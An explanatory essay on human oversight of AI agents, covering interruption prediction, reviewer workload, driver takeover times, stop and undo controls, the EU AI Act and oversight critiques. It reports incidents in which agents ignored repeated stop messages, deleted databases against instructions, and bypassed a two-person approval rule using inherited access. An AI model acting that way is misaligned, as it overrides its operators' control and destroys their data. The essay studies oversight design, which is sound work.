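Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would interrupt, rather than to find errors. The models were given the current web page, the earlier steps and the action the agent was about to take. Training raised one model's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3%, which is the same accuracy as always predicting "no interruption", because people interrupted at only about one step in seven.

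The model's other published scores, which give a better idea of what it learned, imply that it predicted 8 of the 37 interruptions in the test data and raised 8 false alarms. Half of its alarms were right, compared with one in seven for random alarms, but it missed most of the interruptions.

Guo and colleagues built the models into a browser agent called PlowPilot, which asks the user to step in only when a model predicts that she will want to. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original system. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and the ratings covered things such as effort and control but did not measure how many errors people caught.

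These predictions, like the earlier model of an observer who loses patience, show when people step in rather than when they should. A model trained on the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands would learn that people don't want to be asked about them. To help operators catch errors they would otherwise miss, a system needs examples in which someone has afterwards established the right decision.

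### More runs than one person can read

Even well-timed alerts use up the operator's attention. In the last Magentic-UI study, people took about four minutes to catch an error and caught about 54% of the wrong answers. At that speed, someone who did nothing else could review about 120 runs in an eight-hour day.

Suppose her company's agents complete 400 runs a day and 20 of them contain a serious error. If she picks 120 runs at random, she will see about six of the bad ones and catch about three. Now suppose an automatic detector flags 80% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones. She will have 54 runs to review, 16 of them bad, and will finish in under four hours and catch nearly nine of the bad ones.

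The detector triples the number of errors she catches, but she still misses almost half of those she reviews. To catch more, she needs a display that shows what is wrong with a run once she opens it. She should also start with the runs that could do the most damage, because her accuracy will probably fall during the day, as it did for the testers. A run that sends refunds to customers should come before one that renames files, even if the detector rates it slightly less suspicious.

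If the detector flagged 30% of the good runs instead of 10%, she would have 130 runs to review and would no longer finish. Extra alerts can therefore cause her to miss errors the detector has found.

### Seconds on the road and minutes at a desk

A driver can't put a warning aside for later. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking back control of an automated vehicle. The drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. They were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet.

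Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 metres per second in the left lane, 60 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. Firm braking (5 metres per second squared) would match the lorry's speed in two seconds and use up 10 metres of the gap, so the operator has to start braking within five seconds. If responding takes 2.7 seconds, she has 2.3 seconds to work out that something is wrong. She actually has less, because the car is speeding up.

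Many of the studies also gave drivers an alarm, but the example car gives none. An operator who already knows about the left lane can get ready when the indicator comes on, so she has little left to work out when she sees the lorry. Otherwise, she might use all the time she has to spare wondering whether the car is about to brake. Knowing the weak spot beforehand saves a second or two, which may be enough to prevent the crash.

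Knowing a system doesn't help a driver who isn't paying attention. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents involving automated systems, including a fatal crash in a Tesla using Autopilot. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. It was on for 37 of the last 41 minutes of his final trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

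Unlike a driver with a lorry approaching, the supervisor of a software agent can often pause it and spend ten minutes reading. But sometimes she has just as little time. In one incident, a coding agent was doing a routine task with an access token issued for managing domain names. The token also allowed it to delete data, and in about nine seconds the agent erased a company's main database and all the backups stored with it, too fast for anyone to have read a summary.

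An operator's time to read therefore depends more on whether she can undo the agent's next action than on whether the agent drives a car or writes code. The summary can come after an action she can undo, but otherwise it has to come before. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and developers are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need approval for about four of them, few enough for someone to read each request properly.

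Claude made that estimate itself by judging single actions, often with little knowledge of the surrounding system. Such a judgement can go wrong in a case like the deleted database, where the company's ability to recover depended on where it kept its backups.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its actions

An operator who decides to step in needs controls that work. In 42 of the incidents collected by Wang and colleagues, someone recognised a problem but failed to regain control. In another 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved agents leading the task. The incidents come from public reports, which probably favour dramatic failures, so the counts don't show how common each problem is.

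In the best-known case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent begin deleting the emails in her inbox. She noticed the error and rightly decided to intervene, but the agent carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In the earlier model of takeovers that may fail, her chance of success was close to zero from her phone and close to one from her computer. The agent has to interpret a stop message typed into a chat like any other instruction, so the stop control should act on the program directly.

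A clean stop also has to cover actions already under way. An Australian telecommunications company had a program that kept sending technicians to places where nobody needed them, even while staff were trying to stop it. Halting the program doesn't bring back technicians already on the road. For an agent that issues refunds, a useful display after a halt might read "14 refunds sent, 1 in progress, 9 waiting". The operator can then cancel the nine, find out what happened to the one in progress and contact the bank about any of the 14 that were wrong.

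Stopping at once isn't always safest. If an agent is halfway through moving records from one database to another, an immediate halt could leave some records in both and others in neither. It may be better to let the agent finish the current batch first. Before the operator presses the stop button, she needs to know whether it halts the agent immediately or after the current batch. When she later hands control back, the agent needs to be told what she changed, or it may repeat or undo her work.

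Whether an operator can reverse an agent's action depends on what the agent has left intact. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent deleted an entire section of the drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore her place. Designers have to prepare for reversal before the agent acts, for example by making it move files to a bin or by keeping backups that its credentials can't access.

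Instructions are a weak substitute for such limits. One coding agent deleted a company's database although the founder had told it to make no changes. At Amazon, a rule required two people to approve changes to live systems, but an agent assigned to fix a bug inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An operator who reads "the agent may not change live systems" in a summary should find out whether the agent lacks the access or has only been told not to use it.

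### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires some of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants. Cars fall under separate vehicle rules. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, monitor them and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

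The duty to make limitations understandable is close to the purpose of a policy summary, although the Act doesn't prescribe a format. If cutting the power would make things worse, as with the half-moved records, the requirement of a safe state rules out a button that does only that.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

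### Whether people can do what supervision asks of them

*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the Act, argues that the Act's idea of oversight rests on doubtful assumptions about people's judgement and what they can know. Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They say that supervisors need knowledge of the agent, a view of what it is doing, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they examined, designers mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and neglected the knowledge people need to decide when to use them.

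In one example, a system of five agents had to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. If users can't realistically check such a record but remain responsible for the outcome, they take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. Better agents don't remove the problem, because people find it harder to stay alert when failures are rare.

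Testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which is strong evidence for this view, at least where people have to approve one action after another. One reply is that software can share the work, as the automated check did in the same test. Passi and Singh would probably partly agree, since they recommend automated alerts and simplified summaries for novices, and detailed records for experts doing high-stakes work.

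But an automatic check missed a mistake in one of their own cases. In a biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's result happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the automatic test. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

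A summary that included the line "averages based on 1 fly" could have caught this, because any biologist would have seen at once that it was wrong. No rule against destructive commands would have caught it, and neither would a better test of the final number.

For another task in the same laboratory, the lead researcher checks a simple graph of two of the fly's legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He can see this in a moment without reading the agent's log. But this graph can also miss errors, since it still looks right if the agent's labels are all off by one video frame. An ordinary program could check for that by comparing the frame numbers in the two files.

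This suggests that software, which doesn't get tired, can check every command and frame number, while people judge whether the method makes sense and the result is what they wanted. The fieldwork comes from a single laboratory, so it can't show how often either kind of check would be enough.

People can oversee an agent only if they have the time and the authority. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or order it to repeat a task, and to treat reviewing as part of the job. The reviewer with 54 flagged runs would need almost four hours a day set aside for reviewing.
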